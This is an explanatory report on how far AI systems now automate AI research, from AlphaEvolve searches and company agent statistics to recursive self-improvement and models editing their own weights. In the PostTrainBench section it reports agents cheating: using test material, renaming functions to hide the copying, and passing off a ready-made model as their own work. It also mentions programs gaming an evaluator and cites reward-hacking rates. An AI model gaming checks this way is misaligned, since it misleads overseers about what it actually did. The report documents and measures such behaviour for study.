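The method has since spread beyond Google's researchers. Tamulevičius, a Google engineer, has announced that AlphaEvolve is generally available to the company's cloud customers. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source alternative, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

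### Learning to play poker

In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to look for learning algorithms for games such as poker, where players can't see everything. One of their starting points was counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method in which a program plays against itself many times. After each round, the program works out how much better each other action would have done at every decision, and adds this "regret" to a running total. In the next round it favours the actions with the highest totals. Its final strategy is an average over the rounds.

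AlphaEvolve could rewrite three parts of this method: how to add up regrets, how to turn them into a strategy, and how to average the strategies. The language model was essentially told to modify the code to improve the score. The score was exploitability, which measures how much players could gain by switching to the best possible reply, so lower is better. Li and colleagues chose four small games for the evaluator and kept fourteen others for testing.

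Compared with the human-designed methods in the study, the winning algorithm had the lowest exploitability on 15 of the 18 games and was among the top three on all of them. It was also needlessly complicated. Li and colleagues removed its features one at a time and found that some helped on the four training games but very little elsewhere. They then built a simpler version with only three of its ideas. One was to leave the first 500 rounds out of the average, so that poor early play doesn't affect the final strategy.

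The simplified algorithm's exploitability was about six times higher than the original's on a typical training game, but about 24% lower on a typical unseen game. The search had fitted its algorithm to the four games in the evaluator, much as a network can memorise its training examples. The 500 rounds may also partly reflect the evaluation, since Li and colleagues scored every algorithm of this type after 1,000 rounds.

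A parallel search on a different family of game-playing algorithms also produced a complicated winning algorithm that people could simplify and improve. Li and colleagues call the whole process "human-in-the-loop, not fully autonomous", because a person had to judge which parts to keep. The published algorithms come from a single run of the search, so nobody knows whether a second run would have found the same ideas.

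### Is the human part the real design work?

People set limits on all of these searches, and then did something with the results.

| Search | What people let it change | What people chose as the score | What people did with the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le's controller | Filters and connections | Accuracy on 5,000 photographs | Tuned its training settings and widened it |
| AutoML-Zero | Short programs built from 65 operations | Accuracy on small sorting tasks | Cleaned up the code and retuned its constants |
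| Disco57 and Disco103 | The weights of the learning rule | Reward in 57 or 103 games | Studied what its predictions tracked |
| FunSearch | One function in a larger program | Size of the cap set | Read the code and spotted the symmetry |
| Li and colleagues | Three parts of a known method | Exploitability in four games | Removed the parts that didn't generalise |

The case for treating the human part as incidental is strongest for the search space, which people now specify in much less detail. They had to list every filter size in 2016 but can now hand over a whole codebase. The human knowledge has mostly moved into the starting material, though, rather than disappeared. Systems like AlphaEvolve start from a language model that has learned from an enormous amount of human code. AutoML-Zero, which had very little human knowledge built in, went through trillions of candidates to reach techniques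 that engineers already knew. The reliance on human code doesn't give engineers much security, because the people who wrote it don't have to be there when the search runs.

The evaluator has been harder to automate. It is "typically provided by the user", according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a paper on speeding up calculations on encrypted data, describes a programmer supplying the evaluator, expert instructions and the first version of the code.

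*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied how people do this work, first with experts inside Google and then with eleven outside mathematicians who had access to AlphaEvolve for three months. The Google experts typically had a clear mathematical goal but learned what they had failed to specify only when they saw the results. Some candidate programs got high scores by returning an unexpected type of data that the evaluator mishandled. Results also depended on how people framed the problem. For one problem about packing spheres, AlphaEvolve did better when asked to improve a search procedure than when asked to produce the arrangement directly.

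AI now helps with this as well. In the version that the mathematicians used, an assistant turns a plain description of the problem into a first program and an evaluator, and another AI system checks the set-up for known ways of cheating. In Google's tests, both the drafts and the users' descriptions were sometimes wrong at first. Still, a mathematician who doesn't normally write code can now set up a search, so programming the evaluator no longer always needs a human programmer. Judging whether a high-scoring result is what one wanted takes a different skill, and the mathematicians still did that themselves.

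Gaspard tried to automate another part of the evaluator, the games. Oh and colleagues had trained their rules on games that people designed. GREMLIN replaced these with games generated by random neural networks. On all 26 games in the study, including six that people had designed, agents learned better with a rule trained on sixteen of the random games than with an untrained rule. But DQN outperformed the trained rule on all six human-designed games. Gaspard also chose the general form of the random games and kept only those where a standard learning program could beat simple fixed patterns of play.

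Money limited this experiment. Finding Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's specialised processor cores, while Gaspard had eight shared graphics processors and couldn't afford to train agents on images. A larger attempt might do much better. Money is also the human contribution most likely to matter less over time, because searches get cheaper. Real and Liang note that comparable architecture searches went from needing hundreds of graphics processors to needing one in two years.

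Even if software eventually writes the evaluators and invents the games, something still has to determine whether one evaluator is better than another. Li and colleagues found the overfitting because they had kept fourteen games out of the search. If they had included those games in the evaluator, the search would probably have produced a better algorithm, but they would have needed new games to check it. Whenever a test becomes part of the search, somebody needs another test outside it or has to trust the result unchecked.

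People therefore can't automate the choice of goal just by searching harder, but engineers may still have little left to do. One person could set a broad goal, such as cheaper training, and let software choose the tests for it. Much of what Li and colleagues did afterwards was also fairly routine, and a program could remove features one at a time and rerun the unseen games.

Automated design can go furthest where a precise test exists. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), researchers sought a better bound on how quickly the work of multiplying large matrices grows with their size. AlphaEvolve rewrote an optimisation program, and each version ran for about five hours to produce a bound. The researchers then recalculated the best bound in exact fractions to rule out rounding errors. Nobody has a similarly precise test of whether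 a learning algorithm makes a model honest or careful. Engineers can score such a model on test questions, but agents that cheat can also score well. Automated design will therefore probably advance fastest on speed, cost and measurable skill, and leave people with the goals that are hardest to test.

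## How much of the work of building AI do AI systems now do?

AI systems now write most of the code at Anthropic and do much of the work of running experiments at the leading companies, while people still choose the goals. There is disagreement about how much of the thinking between choosing a goal and carrying out the work agents can do, and the answer depends a lot on who ran the test.

The program searches described so far each automated one piece of design work, but a company that builds a leading model has far more to do. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, divides the work into six phases. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses this list to sort the jobs that its researchers give to agents:

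1. Decide what to work on, what to continue, and where to put people and compute.
2. Design the research ideas and engineering plans.
3. Build the code and the datasets.
4. Run the training and the tests, and keep the hardware working.
5. Analyse the experiments and the finished models.
6. Communicate findings, feedback and decisions.

Suppose a team suspects that a model would learn mathematics faster if it saw the easy problems first. Someone has to decide that the idea is worth a week of compute, design a fair comparison, sort the problems, train two models, check whether the difference between them is real, and persuade colleagues to adopt the method. An AI agent that only sorts the problems does one of these six jobs, though possibly the one that used to take the longest.

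In January 2026, OpenAI's agents mostly produced code. By August they were doing more of everything, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the text they produced. That share alone doesn't prove that people were making the decisions, since a decision takes few words, but OpenAI also says that people set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

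### Writing the code

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Before Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have put the current share at 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code.

The typical Anthropic engineer was adding 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because counting lines of code doesn't measure their quality. Some of the code also does work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.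 Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to spend four years on this, so the fixes didn't save four years of work.

The staff's own estimates are lower. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, had reviewed an earlier survey of the company's staff and thought it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, questions and framing, and its own research had found that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

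Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026, though they don't all agree. Agents are much better at some kinds of code than others. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from August to mid-October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

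### Running the experiments

In the same period, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved watching a training run for problems.

Agents can help when something breaks. Anthropic reports that a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computers with very little explanation. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag that was causing the crashes, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two or three days of work. At OpenAI, several teams have held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them.

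In OpenAI's research organisation, agents now run for more hours than people work. In mid-August 2026, it used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as one agent-workday. By October the average was 5.7 agent-workdays a day per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In September, Fortune (2026) described most users as using agents sparingly and hesitantly, but by October more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents at once. None of these figures measure output, since an agent that spends eight hours trying the wrong fix still adds a full workday to the total.

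Success rates are more informative. When researchers gave OpenAI's agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents finished 23% without human intervention in March and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents. If they have learned what agents are good at, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same. Agents also often succeed because someone corrects them. In its September report, OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

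At Anthropic, Claude succeeded on 76% of the staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. That is higher than OpenAI's figure for something that sounds similar, but the two are hard to compare because the companies' tasks differed and Claude itself judged whether each session had succeeded.

Anthropic has since tried to estimate how much of all its research and development Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that the share was 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, with tasks weighted by how long they would take people. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings, but it is probably the closest anyone has come to a single figure for how much of the work AI does.

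### Improving a score

AI agents do their best research when someone gives them a number to improve. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

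These numbers depend heavily on how slow the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading them as a speed-up of real training. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, working on code that Google's engineers had already tuned carefully. Comparing the models with each other is more useful because they all started with the same code.

In April 2026, Anthropic also published a test in which agents ran a whole research project. It concerned a safety problem: whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The "floor" is how well the weak supervisor does on its own, and the "ceiling" is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. A method's score is the share of the gap that it recovers:

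(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents recovered 97%. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, the researchers would have brought the strong model to about 65% and the agents to about 79%.

The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another. They worked for a total of 800 hours, about ten times what two people work in an ordinary week, and used roughly $18,000 of compute. The result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic puts into production. People had also chosen the problem and created the scoring method, so they had already worked out what progress would look like.

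*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is a similar test set up outside the companies. It gives agents the job of post-training, the stage that turns a raw model, which can only continue a text, into a useful assistant. Each agent receives a small raw model, one of seven benchmarks to improve on, a single graphics processor and ten hours. It has to find its own data and write its own code.

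The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the raw models' average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The assistants that the developers themselves had built from the same models averaged 51.1%. A good part of the agents' gain may have come from teaching the models to answer in the right format, since the raw models reached 18.1% without any training when they were shown a few worked examples.

On some narrow tasks, though, the agents beat the professionals. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one of Google's small models to call software functions correctly 89% of the time, compared with 67% for Google's own version. The agent had optimised only for function calls, whereas Google had used far more compute to build a general-purpose assistant.

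The agents could choose any training method, but they nearly always chose the standard one, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and put their effort into the data and the settings. Some agents cheated. An AI judge flagged Opus 4.6 for using test material in 12 of 84 runs, and in one case the agent had renamed some functions, which disguised the copying. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted a ready-made assistant as its own work. Runs that the judge caught received the raw model's score.

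These results are from March 2026 and are probably out of date. The best score had risen from 9.9% to 23.2% in about six months.

### Answering an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions instead of scores to improve. The questions came from two papers that human teams had not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about how far people can control the "personas" that a language model adopts. The other was about building a tool to detect when the data reaching a model has drifted from the kind it was designed for. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and graphics processors for experiments. Members of the human teams then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

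The agents handled the engineering better than expected. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The organisers stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed their collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

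The graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They liked the agents' first ideas, which resembled their own early attempts, but the agents handled failure badly. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after 5. The other considered six approaches and dismissed them all within 14 hours, based on small tests. It then argued that no such detector could exist, although it had 110 hours left. AI reviewers kept finding serious faults in the drafts, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

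Two papers is a very small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But bias probably doesn't explain the result, because the AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms as the human graders, and a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, failed in most of the same ways.

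Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, whereas Rank and colleagues did. The agents in the Kirgis study began with ambitious claims and gave them up when their experiments didn't support them. They may have given up too easily, but they reported what they found.

### Judging what to try next

Researchers often call the missing skill "taste" or judgement. It includes knowing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

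Anthropic tested a small part of the work of building AI, which is deciding what to do next. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and suggested a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's choice or the person's was better. It preferred the choice of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, 51% of the time, and that of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

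But Anthropic had picked moments when the person's choice was poor. As a control, it ran the same test on 127 moments when the person had chosen well, and the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

Together the two sets give a rough idea of how far the models have to go. Suppose that a share p of a researcher's decisions are like the first set and the rest are like the second. Mythos Preview would then have the better idea in

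0.64p + 0.20(1 − p)

of cases, which reaches one half only when p is about 0.68. In other words, it would have the better idea most of the time only for a researcher who went astray in more than two-thirds of decisions.

The 20% figure understates the models' ability in one respect, because it leaves out suggestions that were as good as the researcher's own decisions. To replace a researcher, an agent only has to match the researcher's good decisions, not improve on them. On the other hand, these decisions were all made within sessions whose goals a person had already set.

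Anthropic argues that taste may matter less than people think. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the architecture behind today's leading language models, appear years apart. In between, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Models may also acquire taste eventually, just as they learned to explain jokes.

Kirgis and colleagues accept that nobody knows how much of AI development depends on open-ended research. But even routine progress requires someone to notice that a fix isn't working and try something else, and their agents were bad at this.

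OpenAI's researchers give some support to both sides. In interviews for the company's November report, they criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They said that people came up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra. But they also said that OpenAI's coding agent helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

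*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes agents that choose their own research questions. A person named the research area in a sentence or two, and the agents produced five papers with no other research input from people. In earlier runs, the wording of those sentences had changed the kind of research the agents produced. AI reviewers considered the five papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop, which has a lower bar than a main conference, and rated their novelty low.

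### Why the company records look better

Most of the evidence from companies suggests that AI development is being automated rapidly, although most outside tests suggest agents can't yet do research alone. Comparing the tests makes these findings easier to reconcile.

| Test | Who measured | Was there a score to improve? | Who chose the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's speed test | The company | Yes | The company |
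| Anthropic's weak-supervisor project | The company | Yes | The company |
| OpenAI's success rates | The company | Sometimes | Researchers, from their own work |
| PostTrainBench | Outside researchers | Yes | Outside researchers |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Outside researchers | No, only reviews | Authors of unpublished papers |

AI companies sell the models they measure and decide which results to publish. They also have information that outsiders lack, because they can see real work and use unreleased models. Outsiders often have to test older or restricted models with less compute. Kirgis and colleagues, for instance, couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, and the company had deliberately limited what Claude Fable 5 could do in frontier AI research.

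The choice of problem probably matters more. An OpenAI researcher who expects an agent to fail at a task can keep the task, and it never enters the statistics. Kirgis and colleagues chose questions that had taken experts months to answer. The company figures also mostly describe people and agents working together, while in the outside tests the agents work alone. In a company, somebody usually checks on the work, and a colleague who suggested trying real data after five hours might have rescued one of the rejected papers.

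A small team from METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team examined internal test results, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about 1.9 times as fast as before. Faster growth in compute didn't explain this, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

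This is a better measure than lines of code or running time because it is based on how good the models are. It is also much smaller than the figures of 8 times the code and 4 times the output. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

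Anthropic's own public figure was slightly lower, with a report that August putting the speed-up from AI at less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic called it plausible that the overall speed-up was more than double. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

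### Which phases have lost the human

People are still involved in every phase of AI development, but least in building. Engineers at Anthropic now mostly direct Claude and review the code it writes, and one employee hadn't personally written any code for about five months. People are only slightly more involved in running experiments. Agents can monitor the machines and repair many faults, but someone still has to be available for the cases the agents get wrong.

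In analysis, agents can find out why a job crashed, because they can test a fix and see whether the job runs. They are much worse at telling whether an experiment has answered a question, because no program returns an error when a conclusion is too broad. Their communication is also uneven. They answer technical questions well enough that people no longer come to office hours, but the two rejected papers were hard to follow, and both exceeded the conference's page limit.

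Agents can take over most of the design work once people have defined a good way to score the results. Without one, they still propose sensible first ideas, but people have to rescue the project when those ideas fail.

People still make most of the decisions, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports letting AI set its research priorities. But agents do influence the choices. With Claude's help, Anthropic's staff now come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue, so deciding what to work on partly means choosing among things Claude helped produce.

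## Would AI that builds AI improve faster and faster?

AI that builds AI would improve faster and faster if each improvement helped it find the next one by enough to outweigh the tendency for easy improvements to be found first. Nobody has measured well which effect is larger. METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, but this is a single speed-up, which could level off.

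The classic argument for runaway growth comes from I. J. Good, who had worked alongside Alan Turing. It appears in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) and has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
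4. Those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first three steps are hard to dispute, but the fourth needs another premise, that each gain in ability leads to enough further gain to cause an explosion. Suppose a machine designs a slightly better successor, which designs a better one in turn, and so on, with each improvement half the size of the one before. The improvements never stop, but their total never exceeds twice the first one.

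*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop could run through a whole research organisation of people, agents, automated tests and computers, rather than a single program rewriting itself. To count as recursive self-improvement, a change must expand the system's capacity to improve, so a model that only gets better at French doesn't qualify. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term, used it in this sense, according to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026).

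### A model with one unknown

Let S be the quality of AI software and R the total amount of research done so far. The simplest model of their relationship is

S = R^r

The exponent r is the number of times S doubles when R doubles once. Suppose also that AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to S.

To double S, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But after each doubling, the AI also works twice as fast. The time a doubling takes therefore changes by a factor of

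2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

| r | New research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed, compared with the last doubling | Ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.74 times | 0.87 times | 5.8 years |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 1.19 times | 24.6 years |

Growth accelerates when r is above 1, is exponential when r is exactly 1, and gradually slows when r is below 1. With r at 1.25, the model produces infinitely many doublings in under eight years, which is impossible. Software on a given set of chips has some limit, so r would have to fall at some point. Even in the slow case, the software becomes about a thousand times better in 25 years.

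Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI's estimates from the history of software include roughly 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and roughly 1.4 for image recognition. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research group, gave a central estimate of 1.2 for AI research, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last if r is 0.4, and 0.6 times as long if r is 3.6.

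More data of the same kind might not narrow this range much. Researchers' computing power grew over the years these estimates cover, so some of the progress attributed to research effort may have come from better hardware. The returns to research by humans may also be a poor guide to the returns to research by AI.

The model also leaves out time lags. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a delay between an improvement in AI and the faster research that results, and allows for the work getting harder as capability advances. A company has to train, test and adopt a better AI system before it can speed up research. If this takes six months, the cycle can repeat at most twice a year, however capable the system is.

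### The steps that stay slow

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, pointed out in 1967 that when you speed up part of a job, the rest soon takes up most of the time. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, and AI does nine weeks' worth of the work ten times as fast. Those nine weeks shrink to 0.9, but the other week doesn't change, so the project takes 1.9 weeks and is about 5.3 times as fast. Even if the AI's part took no time, the project would only be ten times as fast.

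In the returns model, better software stops speeding up research once research reaches this cap of ten times its original speed. With r at 1.25, each doubling then takes 1.74 times as long as the last, instead of 0.87 times.

The usual reply is that the slow part shrinks. If AI takes over nine-tenths of the remaining week, the cap on the speedup rises from tenfold to a hundredfold. Companies also reorganise their work around whatever is slow. This reply works well for tasks that AI can learn, but less well for tasks that take time for other reasons, such as waiting for a long training run to finish.

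Checking proposed improvements could be one of the slow parts. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a survey of recursive self-improvement on a Chinese technology site, cites a paper called RSI Tax in which verification made up 74.8% to 93.6% of the cost. If that is typical, generating the improvements for free would cut the cost by at most about a quarter. The survey also describes a method called ELITE that avoids much of the verification cost by reading the code of several candidate programs and merging the useful parts, without running each program on a full set of tasks.

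### Can more researchers make up for too few chips?

AI researchers learn mostly by running experiments, which require chips. If a company suddenly had a million excellent AI researchers but no new chips, most of them would be waiting to use the existing ones.

How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. More researchers might choose better experiments, stop bad ones earlier, or learn more from small ones. But suppose that doubling the research workforce on the same chips raises output by only 41% (a factor of √2) instead of 100%. If r is still 1.25, each doubling takes 2^(0.8 − 0.5), or about 1.23, times as long as the one before, up from 0.87 times, so progress slows down instead of accelerating.

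In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether research labour and compute can substitute for each other. In their basic analysis, the two were substitutes. Their second analysis accounted for the growing size of the leading models, since an experiment on a tiny model may not reveal much about a huge one. In that analysis, labour and compute were complements, so a shortage of either held back progress. The data cover only four companies over ten years, and the result depended on whether experiments were assumed to grow with the leading models.

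Those who expect an explosion reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If that amount halves each time S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and the factor goes back to 0.87. This holds as long as the experiments don't have to get bigger at the same rate.

AI might also help make better chips. Huxiu reports that OpenAI claims improvements of up to about 14% in a combined measure of a chip's power use, speed and area. But a factory still has to make the new chips, so this loop is much slower than one that runs entirely in software.

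### Agents that rewrite their own code

A few research groups have built small versions of the loop. Many are based on the idea of Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that could rewrite any part of itself once it had proved the change would help. Such proofs are almost never practical. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI introduced in 2025, tests its changes instead of proving that they will help.

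It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and some ordinary code that lets the model read and edit files. The loop then goes like this:

1. Choose an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. Show the agent records of its own failures and have it propose a change to its own code.
3. Have it make the change, which produces a new agent.
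4. Test the new agent on programming tasks.
5. Add it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The archive matters because a change that looks useless now may lead to a good one later. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to compare several attempted solutions. Scores rose less when the original agent did all the rewriting, so the improved agents seem to have been somewhat better at improving themselves.

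The Darwin Gödel Machine can't make a new language model, and the one it used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never changed. An agent like this can learn to use its model well, but the model limits how much it can improve. Clark notes in *Automating AI Research* that the top score on SWE-bench rose from about 2% with Claude 2 in late 2023 to 93.9% with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. New models account for much of that rise.

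Later systems have mostly kept this design. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that people who build software agents now use the term "recursive self-improvement" for loops in which the model stays frozen. On a harder version of the benchmark, ELITE raised an agent's score from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7%, but according to Huxiu it took almost nine times as long.

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on an agent that does AI research. Their system, AIDE², has two loops. An inner agent tries to improve programs on a fixed budget, and an outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code. The system keeps a rewrite only if the new inner agent does better on data it couldn't see while working.

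AIDE² ran for eight days without human help and tried 99 rewrites. It kept seven, and the inner agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A similar agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The improved agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks not used in the search, including one on weather forecasting. Two other runs kept only two and four rewrites.

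Many of the changes were practical. The original agent had put its entire history into every prompt, while the new one used short summaries, which made prompts about fifty times shorter on two of the benchmarks. The new agent also switched strategies when it stopped making progress. On a separate set of tasks, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, although nothing in the loop had rewarded this reduction.

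AIDE² shows no sign of acceleration, though. It found its seven improvements at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so the last two took longer than the two before them. This isn't surprising, because the outer agent, which makes the improvements, was the human-engineered one throughout. The system got better at research, but its improved versions weren't used to improve it further.

Srikanth and colleagues then ran what they call an ignition test. They put an improved agent in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-engineered agent, starting both from the same point. Over three runs each, the agents averaged scores of 0.780 and 0.782. The improved agent seemed to reach that level sooner, in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied so much that the researchers call the result inconclusive. More runs would have cost too much.

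Few others have tried a test like this. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of the 26 that claimed a better improvement procedure, only 4 compared earlier and later versions of it from the same starting point and with the same budget. Only 22% of the 90 repeated the full loop at least twice and checked the results independently.

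Without such checks, a loop can appear to work when it doesn't. Chen and colleagues mention a robotics study in which changes to a robot's skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never managed the task it was supposed to learn.

### A model that edits its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a model modify its own weights rather than the code around it. They gave Qwen3.5 27B, which has 27 billion weights, access to those weights and to its graded answers to mathematics problems. It could write code to change the weights and run itself a limited number of times to see the effects, but it couldn't use gradient descent.

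The best edit raised the model's accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Before the edits, the model had often failed because it got stuck. On one problem, it repeated the same sentence 549 times until it ran out of space. The successful edits reduced this kind of failure, which is useful but different from learning new mathematics.

The gain is permanent in that the edited model needs no special prompt or extra computation. But it didn't build on earlier gains, because every session started from the original weights. The eighth session's edit was better than the earlier ones, but it wasn't added to them. Fan and colleagues report that accuracy "only rises" over the eight sessions, which is true of the best model available after each session, but in five of the eight the model withdrew its edit.

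In another experiment, Fan and colleagues filled eight rows of weights in a copy of the model with noise, after which the copy could solve almost nothing. The undamaged original then repaired the copy. The repaired copy recovered 83% of the original's accuracy on six sets of image problems, even though the original had used only text problems to find the fix.

Size made a large difference. The version with 2 billion weights made no edit, and the one with 9 billion submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Larger models may be much better at this, but Fan and colleagues tested only one family of models.

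### How far up the ladder?

In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers published a roadmap titled *The Last AI Built by Humans*. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes its five levels, which depend on how many of the decisions the AI makes:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out upgrades that people designed |
| 2 | Finds its own weak spots and decides how to fix them |
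| 3 | Decides what the model should learn next |
| 4 | Decides how it adapts after release |
| 5 | Redesigns the improvement process itself |

The researchers sorted 491 papers into these levels. About three-quarters were at Levels 1 and 2, and 5.9% (about 29 papers) were at Level 5.

Researchers have clearly demonstrated Level 2. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the self-editing Qwen model diagnosed their own failures and chose what to change. AIDE² comes closer to Level 5 because it rewrote how a research agent searches, but people set the rule for accepting rewrites and chose the tasks used for scoring. Nobody has shown sustained gains across successive generations of models, which the roadmap treats as an open problem.

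The levels measure who makes the decisions, not how well they turn out. A Level 5 system could redesign its improvement process badly, or do it once and then stall. A Level 1 system that carries out human ideas very quickly might speed up AI development more than either of those would. The roadmap also lets people set the goals, protect the tests and veto releases at Level 5, so reaching that level doesn't necessarily remove humans from the process.

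Some AI researchers consider coding the clearest route to self-improving AI because tests give quick feedback. In robotics, science and medicine, feedback is slower and costs more, so self-improvement that accelerates in software could still be slow in those fields.

### What people predict

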